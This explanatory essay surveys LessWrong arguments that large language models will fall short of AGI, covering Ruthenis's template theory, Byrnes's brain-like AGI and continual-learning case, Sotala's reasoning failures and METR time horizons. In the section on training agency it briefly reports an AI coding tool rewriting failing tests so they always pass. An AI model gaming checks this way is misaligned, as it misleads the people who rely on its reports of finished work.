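# LessWrong bear cases: arguments that large language models will stall short of AGI

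## The dispute and the terms it uses

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and then usually trained further to follow instructions, reason and act. ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. Several LLM companies say they are on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the range of human intellectual work without human steering. A bear case is an argument that LLM progress will fall short of AGI. The term comes from investing, where a bear is someone who expects prices to fall.

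Some of the most detailed bear cases come from LessWrong, an internet forum for people who want to reason better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, founded it in 2009. Members post long essays and argue about them in the comments. Many believe that unless someone first solves hard technical problems, an AI far more capable than people would pursue goals that conflict with human survival. So they care a great deal about timelines, their word for estimates of when AGI will arrive.

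Researchers choose their work partly by when they expect AGI. One who expects it in three years has to work with the models and companies that exist now, while one who expects it in twenty has time to build theory or train students. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about reducing the risk of human extinction, complained in his July 2025 debate with Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, that people working on that risk put too much into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. A commenter on Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* defends putting more into plans for an early arrival, arguing that they are easier to target because less will have changed by then, and that an early arrival would be more dangerous.

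### Sceptics who expect AGI anyway

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, gave the sceptics a label. He defined an "LLM plateau-ist" as someone who thinks that LLMs will stop gaining ability before they become "transformative AI", meaning AI that radically changes the world. Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety and the brain's algorithms, counted himself among the plateau-ists. In the post, published on 27 April, six weeks after GPT-4 came out, he declined to argue that LLMs would plateau. He explained that if his ideas about what LLMs lack were right, publishing them could help someone build dangerous AI sooner.

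Byrnes was answering people who took doubts about LLMs as proof that AI is safe. Sarah Constantin, for instance, had written that AGI is possible and would by default kill everyone, yet she titled her post "Why I am not an AI doomer" because she doubted that bigger LLMs would reach AGI soon. Byrnes thought she should have picked another title. He also did not think a plateau would guarantee decades of safety, since 10 or 20 years is long enough for someone to invent and scale up a technique that barely exists today. He thought a pause on training very large models would probably be good if transformative AI will be a bigger LLM, but probably counterproductive if it will be something else, because researchers who could not scale up would put more work into algorithms.

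Most of the other posts date from the first seven months of 2025. On 13 February Cole Wyeth (2025), who studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally rational agent, argued in *My model of what is going on with LLMs* that LLMs lack some cognitive function people have. At the start of March Thane Ruthenis (2025), an alignment researcher who works on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, published *A Bear Case*. It predicted that LLMs will become useful tools in the economy but never AGI, because they match patterns they have already learned and lose track in long, novel work. On 15 April Kaj Sotala, a long-time contributor to the site, described reasoning failures that had surprised him in LLMs and concluded from them that AGI still needs qualitative breakthroughs. On 23 June Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicted that AGI will come from a different, brain-like paradigm, meaning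 a family of AI methods with its own basic algorithm and way of training. The debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski appeared on 15 July. By March 2026 Byrnes had also explained, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, why he thinks LLMs cannot learn new concepts after training.

LessWrong's moderators curated Ruthenis's post, selecting it for the whole readership. One moderator ranked it among the best bear cases they had read and thought it would be interesting to reread in two years.

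Ruthenis guesses that the missing insights are few and will take 5 to 15 years to find, and that by default everyone dies within a year of someone finding a different approach that works. Byrnes says "probably 5–25 years" and is baffled that so many colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or less. Some readers who agreed with Ruthenis about LLMs objected to his prediction that everyone dies, one of them because it did not seem to follow from the rest of the post. That reader is right, because a weakness in LLMs is no evidence about how their successor would behave. His prediction rests on older arguments about powerful AI of any kind.

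In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to his 2023 post regretting the word "plateau". He pointed out that each new version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the one before, yet chess engines are still not going to take over the world. Someone can believe, as he does, that LLMs will always lack something important without believing that their progress will flatten. Even someone who believes both need not think that AGI is far off. A new benchmark record is evidence against a forecast of flattening, but the LLM that set it may still lack the missing ability.

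### How an LLM is made and used

An LLM contains many adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in passages from a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text and has absorbed much of the knowledge needed to do so. According to Demski, pretraining alone can't take a model beyond human performance because the text comes mainly from people.

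Developers then added further stages of training, and Demski sees each as raising the ceiling. For ChatGPT, released in November 2022, OpenAI used people's judgements of better and worse answers to train the model towards the better ones. This raised the ceiling from what people can write in bulk to what they can recognise as good. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as code that has to pass tests, and writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Training strengthens the reasoning that led to right answers. The direct gains are in tasks with checkable answers, and much of the disagreement between the sceptics and their opponents is about how far those gains carry over to other tasks.

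When generating text, the model produces one token per forward pass, a single run through the network's layers. The number of layers is fixed, so a longer text gives the model more earlier work to consult but doesn't increase the number of sequential steps it can take in one pass. Wyeth and his commenters agreed on this after some discussion. To reason for longer, the model has to write intermediate results as tokens and read them on later passes, as it does in a chain of thought.

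The weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Anything the model learns from a user or a task is held only in the context window, the text it can read at one time, and is lost when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that in healthy people, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly while the cortex adjusts more slowly.

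Developers work around the gap by having a model save notes for itself and write summaries when its context window fills up, so that it can carry on. Irrelevant notes can distract a model. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how Kimi K2.5 always brought up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it. Continual learning means lasting learning from experience while a model is in use. Byrnes reserves the term for learning that changes the model's weights, which excludes notes and summaries.

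### What would count as AGI

The disputants do not share a definition of AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes's test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention. He says humans manage this without outside help, whereas present AIs do parts of the job and need humans to assign tasks and keep the project on track. Ruthenis cares less about the word. He writes in a footnote that readers who insist on applying "AGI" to the best models of 2025 can substitute "autonomous AI" or "innovative AI" without changing his claim.

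Benson-Tilsen's question is whether a system can come to ideas "originarily", by working them out instead of copying them. The ideas need not be new to the world. For example, a child forms the concept of a chair largely on its own and attaches the word afterwards.

Wyeth judges LLMs by their output. When he wrote, LLMs had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and written nothing that anyone would want to read in ten years. A commenter, AnthonyC, objected that almost all humans fail that test too. Wyeth answered that LLMs know far more than any human, which makes their failure more surprising and suggests that something is missing. He also offered an easier test that LLMs had not passed, which was to complete a project that would take a mediocre mid-level employee a week or a month. AnthonyC then asked what he would think if an LLM were the main contributor to a paper in pure mathematics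 or theoretical physics. Wyeth said it would completely change his mind if the results were true and reasonably novel.

One commenter under Byrnes's 2023 post distrusts any list of abilities because a child is generally intelligent and a calculator is not. The choice of test matters because an LLM could prove an important theorem, and so meet Wyeth's condition, but still be unable to run a company.

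### The case for AGI within a few years

Byrnes estimates that probably more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. More computing power, more data and new kinds of training have made successive LLMs better, and people with short timelines see no reason for this improvement to stop before AGI.

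Their favourite measurement is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and hires professionals to do them to measure how long each one takes a human. It then runs a model on the same tasks, relates the model's success rate to the human times, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

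Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the horizon doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and has doubled every four months since. At the faster rate, it grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two, so it would reach very long tasks within a few years if the trend continued.

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, also gives reasons to be cautious about METR's time horizons. The tasks are fairly cleanly specified and come from coding and related work, where automatic checks are plentiful and reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks works best. Coding is only one part of AI research, so a long horizon there does not show that a model could run a laboratory. The hired professionals see the code for the first time, and someone who knew it well might in some cases finish in a tenth of the time, which would make the model's horizon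 look much shorter. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is also a low bar. METR's rule of thumb is that, of the tasks at a model's horizon, the model always solves about a third, sometimes solves a third and never solves the rest. More attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes solves. The rise on METR's tasks is real, but it is weaker evidence about the messy work that most of the sceptics' tests for AGI involve.

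In the July 2025 debate, Demski defended short timelines. According to Benson-Tilsen, Demski gives about even odds that a general intelligence that rapidly improves itself will exist by 2029. Demski admits that his estimate shifts to decades when he has been talking with Benson-Tilsen, and to single-digit years when he has been talking with Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research until it far surpasses humans.

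Benson-Tilsen wanted the reasoning spelled out. In his reconstruction, AIs keep mastering new tasks, and although they may still do badly at truly novel ones, current research will soon fix that too. He asked what justifies expecting the same progress on novel tasks. He thinks a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search, and that humans have found few of them so far.

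Demski first argued that GPT-1 wrote at roughly elementary-school level in 2018, GPT-4 at undergraduate level in every subject in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus at graduate level a year later, and that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would not be a coincidence, because LLMs learn from text that humans wrote. Demski granted that this invalidated the argument as he had put it. He argued instead that the companies had twice in four years introduced a new kind of training, and he expects them to do so again.

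He also doubts that LLMs are limited to what people already know. He thinks they might draw every conclusion that follows from combining existing knowledge, and perhaps infer new generalisations. He cites an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained LLMs on the inputs and outputs of an unspecified Python function and found that the models could sometimes write out its code. The models inferred something their training text didn't state, though recovering a function from examples is a much smaller achievement than founding a new branch of mathematics.

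The two men largely agreed about the failures. LLMs had explained textbook category theory to Demski without any errors he could find, then made basic mistakes when he asked for a slightly unusual application. When asked for new proofs, they tended to assume what they were supposed to prove, and this was harder to spot in newer versions. He suspected the cause was training that favours giving an answer over admitting uncertainty, which developers could correct, but he took seriously the possibility that LLMs are simply bad at extending ideas to new cases. As evidence against that possibility, he cited the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on about as much language as a person learns from, in which entrants reached the level of GPT-2. GPT-2 is a weak model, and the result is better evidence about how much text LLMs need than about whether they can come up with ideas.

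At a live session of the debate, an attendee named Mateusz had objected that even if Demski could propose a patch for every shortcoming Benson-Tilsen named, he should still expect others that nobody had named yet. Demski answered that AI developers, unlike people trying to keep a superintelligence safe, can fail and try again as often as they like. He also argued that developers don't have to find every patch themselves, because LLMs that were good enough at AI research could take over the search even if they still lacked much that humans have.

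## Thane Ruthenis's case: LLMs match learned patterns and cannot sustain long, novel work

Ruthenis doubts that LLMs will become good enough at AI research to discover what they lack. In March 2025, he gave a probability of about 80% to the forecast in *A Bear Case* that LLMs would become useful tools but never AGI. He accepted the scaling laws, which describe how a model's error in predicting text falls as developers add computing power and data, but he denied that predicting text better is the same as getting smarter.

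### Templates

Ruthenis thinks LLMs' abilities are uneven in a different way from people's. Someone who can do one task can usually do a very similar one, whereas an LLM may do the first brilliantly and fail the second. In a picture he adapted from Wyeth, similar problems lie close together, and an LLM's competence is a scatter of separate points, each with a small neighbourhood around it. The points are problems whose solutions were in the training data. LLMs seem to generalise further than that, he argues, because people have a poor idea of what the training data contain.

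Ruthenis calls the stored solutions templates. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (Sotala, 2025) quotes a passage in which he explains that an LLM retrieves the template closest to the problem, fills in some details and solves the result. A person may also start with a template, but then builds a new model of the actual problem and corrects it until it fits. He compares the person's approach to colouring in an irregular outline with a pencil, and the LLM's to covering it with paper cutouts of various shapes. Enough cutouts can come close to matching any outline, but a complicated one requires a far bigger collection.

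Templates would also explain why LLMs get lost in long work. As a project goes on, each decision depends on earlier ones, and the situation resembles what the model memorised less and less. Ruthenis uses "agency" to mean staying on target in such unfamiliar situations. He thought LLMs in early 2025 were as bad at this as GPT-3.5 had been, and pointed to coding agents that broke down once a codebase became complex enough and game-playing agents that escaped from loops only by accident.

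A commenter under Sotala's post identified a weak point in the theory. Nobody has a principled way to tell which problems are new to a model trained on a large share of what people have written, so when an LLM succeeds, a sceptic can always suppose that a similar solution was in the training data. The commenter was working on a better test, in which a model has to run experiments to work out the rules of a randomly generated system.

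Another reader objected that his own writing comes from a mind that reflects and pursues goals, so a model that predicted it well enough would need those abilities too. Ruthenis agreed that perfect prediction would require agency. But he thought that a model could reduce its error more easily by memorising more facts, and that developers would run out of data and computing power before training forced the model to learn agency. The reader doubted this, because models learn an approximate method of addition instead of memorising every sum.

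### Who supplies the judgement

Ruthenis thinks LLMs impress so many people despite these limits mainly because of eisegesis, which means reading your own ideas into a text. Someone who brainstorms with an LLM ignores the useless suggestions, follows up the promising one and interprets vague wording in whatever way makes sense. The user adds very little information this way, since picking the one good idea out of 32 takes only five yes-or-no choices. But Ruthenis thinks the conversation would make no progress without those choices, because an LLM left to itself picks the good idea no more often than chance.

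He applied this to reports of AI making discoveries. In one case, he wrote, the scientists had chosen the problem because they already knew there was an easy discovery to make, which he counted as about 90% of the work. They then picked the right hypothesis from the several the model generated. He also suspected that a more appealing personality makes a model seem smarter. OpenAI's research tool Deep Research impressed him until he got used to its style and noticed how little its reports contained.

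Ruthenis's claim about chance could be tested by having a model rank its own ideas before any person sees them, but he offered impressions instead of a measurement.

### Sotala's reasoning failures

Sotala collected failures on tasks that he thought an LLM should manage easily, given its other abilities. One was a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three board, which the model had to rearrange in the fewest moves. Claude 3.7 made illegal moves, and pieces vanished and reappeared in its diagrams, although its chain of thought recorded several rounds of double-checking. GPT-4.5 called its 30-move solution "carefully reasoned and optimized", but the shortest solution has 15 moves. Claude could describe a suitable method but did not use it until Sotala steered it there. When he first asked how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable search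 algorithm, and when he then gave it the same puzzle, it wrote the program and found the answer.

Other failures came from writing fiction with Claude. It gave a toddler the inner life of an older child, and had a character touch an item in her jacket pocket after she had left the jacket in a closet. It also suggested that two federal agents pose as health inspectors to get into a hospital, though they could have used their own legal authority. Sotala thought Claude had used a stock undercover plot without checking whether it made sense, as Ruthenis's theory would predict. A commenter pointed out that real law enforcement agents sometimes pose as members of other agencies.

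The closest thing to a controlled test in Sotala's post is a 2024 study in which Xie and colleagues trained LLMs on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The models solved the training puzzles almost perfectly and struggled with slight variations, but training also consistently made them better at puzzles they had not seen. So the models were both memorising and learning to reason, and the template theory explains only the memorising.

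Newer models soon passed some of the tests. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini-high solved the sliding puzzle within days of the post, o3 by writing a search program. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the right algorithm but did not run it, and answered 23. Sotala's post also included a report of o1 repeatedly losing at tic-tac-toe to the same trap. In August 2025, the standard GPT-5 still fell for that trap, but the version that reasons before answering blocked it.

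Similar basic errors continued into 2026. *Opus 4.6’s Simple Reasoning Errors in the Wild* (2026) is a report by a user who builds separate agents to check Claude's work but still kept finding mistakes that a good high school student would spot immediately. Claude Opus 4.6 also solved an open problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for weeks, so a model can solve a research problem and still make elementary mistakes. Opus 4.6 is no longer the newest Claude, and reports like this don't measure how often a model fails.

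Sotala had said in advance that models passing his tests would not change his mind, because developers could train a model on each one and he expected new failures to turn up elsewhere. It would shift his view if generalisation again improved with model size at the rate it once had. He was initially 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture, but cut this to 30% at most after a discussion in the comments. Claude could often correct a mistake once he pointed it out, so he realised that training a model to keep checking its output for anything strange or contradictory might catch most mistakes.

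### Can training teach agency?

Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to turn LLMs into reliable tools for the tasks they train on, and to help little elsewhere. A program can check whether a proof is valid but not whether the theorem was worth proving, and software can pass its tests without doing what the customer wanted. Models also learn to get around such tests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had complained that it rewrote failing tests so that they always passed.

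In the comments under *A Bear Case*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ruthenis agreed that the key ability was long-horizon agency, which means pursuing a goal through a long, complicated task without losing track of it. Ruthenis saw little progress in this ability and expected little more. Kokotajlo thought LLMs had probably been getting better at it for years, and that training on many different kinds of task would make the skill general. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could replace a really good software engineer at a leading AI company.

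Kokotajlo conceded that a model trained to prove simple lemmas would not learn which lemmas are worth proving. But he argued that a model trained on theorems that take many months of exploration could succeed only by learning which intermediate results are useful. Ruthenis replied that such a model could not get started, because it would almost never succeed and so would have almost nothing to learn from.

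If a proof requires 20 good choices in a row and the model makes each one correctly half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If developers let it try each problem 64 times, every attempt fails on more than 99.99% of problems. Those attempts all get the same reward, zero, so the training program has no basis for strengthening some over others. On average, developers would need to run more than 15,000 such problems to see a single success. If each attempt is a million tokens long, as Ruthenis imagined, that success takes about a trillion tokens.

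Kokotajlo answered that models could learn from a curriculum of progressively longer problems. He guessed that the companies would double both the number of training problems and their average length every six months. In the example, the model would start with proofs that need only five good choices. It would succeed about twice in 64 tries, which is enough to learn from. If that training raised its success rate on each choice from 50% to 90%, it would complete the 20-choice proof 12% of the time.

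Ruthenis predicted that this would "somehow not work" beyond a certain length. He thought that handling unfamiliar complexity would require the model to represent problems differently, and that its attempts were unlikely to produce such a representation for training to reward. He had expected reasoning models to discover a compact method for reasoning productively at any length. Instead, he thought, each model had a fixed limit, and OpenAI had to train harder to extend it from o1 to o3. He expected agents to follow the same pattern, at a steeply growing cost. In the example, a model that makes 90% of its choices correctly would complete a 100-choice project only once in about 38,000 attempts.

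Both men expected time horizons to lengthen somewhat, so longer horizons alone do not show who was right. They disagreed about how much training each extension would take and whether the skill would carry over to unfamiliar work.

### Abilities that training might uncover

Vladimir Nesov, another regular commenter, questioned Ruthenis's confidence that LLMs lacked agency. He cited a study that let small models attempt the same mathematics problem up to 10,000 times. Even a model with 70 million weights, tiny by current standards, sometimes reached correct answers that seemed far beyond it. If a model already makes correct attempts occasionally, a series of gradually harder problems could make them common.

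Nesov's main example was the paper s1, which trained a model on only 1,000 examples of worked reasoning. The model could then reason at length, and it did better the longer it reasoned. Nesov doubted that 1,000 examples could teach this ability from scratch, and concluded that they had mostly drawn out an ability already hidden in the pretrained model. Pretrained models might have hidden agency in the same way.

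Ruthenis replied that reasoning had shown early signs. Users had found almost immediately that telling a model to think step by step improved its answers, but no known prompt made a model pursue a goal with determination. He thought that if models had agency, it should have appeared by GPT-4. Nesov answered that the step-by-step prompt had never produced the long, self-correcting reasoning he meant, which came only with reinforcement learning, and that the 1,000 examples became available only after that.

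Nesov is right that failing to prompt an ability out of a model is weak evidence that the ability is missing. But s1 is evidence about reasoning, and nobody in the exchange had a comparable set of examples that produced agency. Ruthenis cited a similar result to argue that reinforcement learning only draws out what a model already has. He included the possibility that some simple trick would work in his remaining 20%.

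### Demski's research notes

Demski joined the thread after Claude 4 came out in May 2025. He had been trying LLMs on his own research every few months since 2022, and until the end of 2024 they had only wasted his time. Claude 3.7 was the first model that could answer questions about his notes fairly accurately. Getting back into a large project used to take him a day to a week, and Claude made this much faster.

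He tried to turn a rough intuition into a proof with Claude 4 Opus. He gave it all his notes and asked for definitions, assumptions, a theorem and a proof. It usually handled what was already clear in the notes, and sometimes the next step or two, before it went wrong. He then revised the notes himself and tried again. When he got stuck, he sometimes turned to o3-pro, which could waste a lot of his time with circular proofs but occasionally gave him exactly the insight he needed.

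He agreed that he was supplying much of the judgement. But reading his own meaning into the output could not alone explain how many correct formulas the model had written, or why a method that used to fail now worked. He attributed both to a "conceptual resolution" that keeps getting finer in LLMs, just as image generators that once drew only a single figure well can now draw several.

Ruthenis accepted the improvement and said it was the kind he would have expected, though he admitted he had not predicted it in advance. He pointed out that Demski had usually done 90% of the work before a good idea appeared. He would worry if an LLM rapidly got better at producing and developing new ideas by itself, and he thought resolution was improving more slowly than it had between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Demski disagreed. He said LLMs already had enough resolution for many everyday tasks, so people no longer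 noticed when it doubled, but his own work was near the limit and he felt "very rapid improvement" there. Ruthenis conceded that he might be wrong and that LLMs might become superhuman at generating ideas by around 2030.

### Surer, with four scenarios

In September 2025 Ruthenis commented on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), a reply to people who took the disappointing launch of GPT-5 as proof that AGI was far off. Ruthenis agreed that AI was progressing but was surer than ever that this progress did not lead to AGI. After months of using o3 for mathematics and Claude Opus 4.1 for programming, he found both worse at agency and real understanding than he had expected.

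To explain how a system could behave intelligently without being intelligent, Ruthenis imagined an enormous flowchart that lists what an intelligent being would do in every possible situation. An infinite flowchart would behave exactly like that being, but the resemblance would weaken quickly as the chart shrank. He put LLMs in the same category as Cyc, a project that took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to enter common-sense rules by hand in the hope that general intelligence would emerge. He wrote that an LLM the size of a planet might imitate intelligence well enough to kill everyone, but he doubted that any company could afford one big enough.

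Nesov replied that LLMs' results at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad meant people could no longer rule out AGI from models of about the current size. He thought these models mainly lacked continual learning, a gap that is also central to Byrnes's case.

In October, Ruthenis divided the possibilities into four scenarios. He describes LLMs as "sleepwalking" because they seem to respond to a remembered problem instead of the one in front of them.

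| Scenario | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Already awake | LLMs are generally intelligent now and improve steadily until they far surpass people | 5% |
| Impending awakening | LLMs are not generally intelligent yet, but further progress suddenly makes them so | 10% |
| Sleepwalking Singularity | LLMs never become generally intelligent, but they automate the research that improves LLMs | 5% |
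| Dead to the world | LLMs never become generally intelligent and cannot automate that research either | 80% |

Ruthenis warned that the numbers were rough, and his 80% included some cases where LLMs automate their own research but the result is disappointing. In the more dramatic version of the third scenario, AI could do a thousand years of human work in hours and still get 9.9 minus 9.11 wrong. So the first three scenarios could all be dangerous. The 80% matches his estimate from March, which suggests he had become surer of his explanation but had not changed his overall forecast much.

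### Mathematics without new ideas

Ruthenis now also held that LLMs could automate formal mathematics in all four scenarios. By this he meant that a model given a precisely stated theorem would produce, within hours, a proof or disproof that would have taken a mathematician a decade.

A mathematician who worked on one theorem for ten years would probably have to invent new concepts along the way. Ruthenis argues that people need such concepts, which pack many details into one idea, because they can hold only about seven things in mind at once and can learn only so much in a lifetime. An LLM can keep far more in its context window and was trained on far more mathematics, so it may instead find an obscure theorem that fits the problem, or combine a hundred known results that no one person would have combined. He thinks inventing probability theory or quantum mechanics is a different kind of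 task, because it requires someone to decide what the concepts and questions should be.

This makes his theory harder to refute. When a reader asked in March what would change his mind, his list included an LLM scoring well on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems that each carry a $1 million prize. He had also warned that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might fail. AI has since resolved problems from that list. But under the view he gave in October, a proof alone no longer shows that LLMs are generally intelligent, however hard the problem.

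He had already drawn this distinction in the March comments, before these results. There he separated proving a given statement from choosing one worth proving, and doubted that LLMs would get good enough at the first to solve Millennium Problems. The results therefore count against his estimate of how far template matching can go, but leave open whether LLMs can come up with new concepts.

Ruthenis admits he cannot define innovation precisely. If a proof counts as a recombination of known results just because an LLM produced it, no proof could count against his view. Mathematicians could avoid this problem by judging proofs without knowing who or what wrote them, and recording which ones introduce a concept that other people go on to use. Ruthenis also makes a prediction that does not depend on the definition. In the scenario he considers by far the most likely, people remain the bottleneck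 in AI research.

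## Steven Byrnes's case: LLMs cannot learn new concepts after training, and another kind of AI will

Unlike Ruthenis, who argues from what LLMs get wrong, Byrnes starts from a system that already works, the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that human intelligence comes mainly from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and that the cortex runs a learning algorithm nobody has worked out yet. He expects AGI to come from a similar algorithm, and calls this kind of AI brain-like AGI.

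The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks the cortex starts out mostly random and uses much the same algorithm throughout to learn vision, language and reasoning. Humans have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body, so he infers the algorithm is fairly simple. People with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, although their ancestors on the African savannah were never selected for the ability to build rockets.

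Someone who takes over a restaurant learns the job by doing it. Byrnes finds that people who expect LLMs to become AGI usually imagine someone preparing the LLM for the job through a development project, such as collecting the emails of successful restaurateurs or building a simulated restaurant for training. He expects brain-like AGI to learn the job as a person does. A commenter thought the difference would hardly matter if AIs could carry out such projects quickly and cheaply. Byrnes agreed that it would hardly matter in that case, but said the projects are often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because the data do not exist.

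The brain shows that some algorithm can do these things, but that doesn't rule out LLMs doing them too. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says he believes that no amount of extra data, reinforcement learning or supporting software will enable LLMs to do them, but he declines to argue the point.

Some readers doubted that the cortex is so different from an LLM. One, who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deeper in the brain, thought the cortex builds a huge predictive model of the world, roughly as an LLM does. On that view, LLMs lack functions that other parts of the brain perform, and an LLM with those additions could be AGI. Another reader pointed out that several rivals to the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, match it without substantially beating it, and concluded that most gains come from scale. A third replied that the rivals might all share a limit because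 they belong to the same general approach. Nobody can settle the question by directly comparing the cortex's algorithm with an LLM's, because neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex.

### Imitating a learner

In March 2026 Byrnes supplied part of the missing argument. It is about imitation learning, which means training a model to reproduce another agent's recorded behaviour. Pretraining is imitation learning on human text.

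His example is a network that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error. The network estimates how many points each move will eventually earn, and a program adjusts its weights as the results come in. It starts with random weights and no expert games to copy, and improves over a million steps. Suppose a transformer learns to predict the network's next move from a record of those steps. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it play by choosing the most likely move each time. Byrnes says that over the next ten million moves, the original network would keep improving until it used strategies the transformer had never seen, but the transformer would not, even with a context window long enough to hold every move.

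The network improved because its weights kept changing. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of those changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search every possible program, so it would find the network's learning algorithm and run it. Training a transformer searches a much smaller set, the functions that a transformer with fixed weights can compute, and produces the closest match it finds. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the results of a large learning algorithm is to run that algorithm.

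Byrnes accepts that a transformer can imitate a little learning. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that reading examples in the context window can have the same effect as a few weight updates. But he thinks this falls far short of what a person learns over 20 years in a new career.

Other researchers claim to have trained transformers to imitate the process of learning, and a commenter cited an agent that seemed to outscore the learner whose records it had trained on. Byrnes suspected that the graph showed only the start of the learner's training, and that the agent had also trained on the learner's later, better play. The commenter checked and conceded this, but still thought the agent might have learned some tasks unlike those in its training. As a cleaner test, Byrnes proposed ending the training records well before the learner reaches its best play, to see whether the agent improves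 beyond that point.

Another commenter tried something similar on a very small scale. He trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training runs lasted 50 steps, and the network kept learning until the 100th. So a network can imitate a learning rule and run it for longer than it was shown. But this rule only has to track how often each machine has been tried and what it has paid, which is much easier than building up new concepts.

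### The linear algebra test

Byrnes also claims more broadly that an LLM can use a set of concepts fluently only if nearly all of them are already in its weights. He proposes testing this by training an LLM on data without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. The test is whether the LLM can then answer hard questions that the books do not answer, and extend the subject.

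Byrnes predicts that an LLM couldn't learn linear algebra from textbooks it was given after training. Linear algebra is a web of ideas like matrices, rank and eigenvectors, and a typical textbook sentence explains one unfamiliar idea in terms of another. A person with the same books would also be lost at first, but over weeks or months her brain would change until the sentences made sense. Byrnes compares the LLM to a man from 30,000 BC who is given a database of 1,000 textbooks and told to design a cheaper laser scanner. The man could look up a safety limit for pulsed lasers without knowing what a laser was.

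Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had yet run the experiment he proposed, so he offered indirect evidence. LLM companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data. Some people doing very original work report that LLMs get confused and fall back on familiar ideas. LLMs also do best at self-contained tasks and are more likely to fail in a company's peculiar codebase, where many complications depend on one another and aren't described on the internet.

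A skilled newcomer to a software project could take over a self-contained task almost at once, but would need months to learn the codebase. Byrnes thinks METR's eight-hour tasks are self-contained. He argues that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take a century of reading day and night, could do them without learning anything new. If he is right, longer time horizons on such tasks are weak evidence about whether LLMs can learn new concepts.

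Byrnes's indirect evidence fits Ruthenis's template theory equally well, as well as the milder view that LLMs can learn new concepts from their context but do it badly. The test would need a control, because removing everything that depends on linear algebra would take out much of modern physics, statistics and computer science, and the model might fail because it knew too little in general. Researchers could train a second copy of the model on the same textbooks. If that copy could extend the subject and the first could not, the result would strongly support Byrnes's claim.

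### Can notes carry understanding forward?

A commenter named Alex agreed that the LLMs of early 2026 would fail the test, but thought later ones might pass it by writing notes to themselves. He and Byrnes disagreed about how far a model can build one new idea on another while its weights stay fixed.

A model with 100 layers can take at most about 100 sequential steps in one forward pass. To understand eigenvectors, it first has to understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. Byrnes argues that if all of these concepts are new, the model runs out of layers before it gets to eigenvectors.

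Each token the model writes goes back into its first layer, so over 10,000 tokens the model could in principle take a million steps in sequence. But a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries back at most 17 bits of information, while the activations behind that choice may consist of thousands of numbers.

Alex thought this could be enough. Once the model had worked out what a matrix is, it could write an explanation suited to how it reads. On later passes, the early layers would quickly turn that explanation into a rich internal representation, which the model would store and use while writing further tokens. The stored representation would serve the same purpose as updated weights. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write better explanations and try another when one didn't help.

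Byrnes answered that the notes amount to a longer textbook. He argued that because the weights have not changed, the model reads the books and the notes "with fresh eyes" on every pass and can't understand either. He thinks no possible text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra. Alex agreed that this would settle the matter if true, and became a little less confident. He still thought such a text might exist for a near-future model.

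Another reader agreed with Byrnes, then wondered what would happen if the first layer could directly read the last layer's output for the previous token. That would remove the 17-bit bottleneck, and some researchers are already working on models that reason this way.

The limit on layers does not by itself prove Byrnes's case. Finding a good definition can take far more steps than understanding it, which is why students can learn in an hour what mathematicians took decades to discover. A model might therefore use thousands of tokens to find a definition that it could afterwards read in a few layers. The argument depends on how many new concepts can accumulate before reading the notes takes more layers than the model has, and neither man had a measurement of that.

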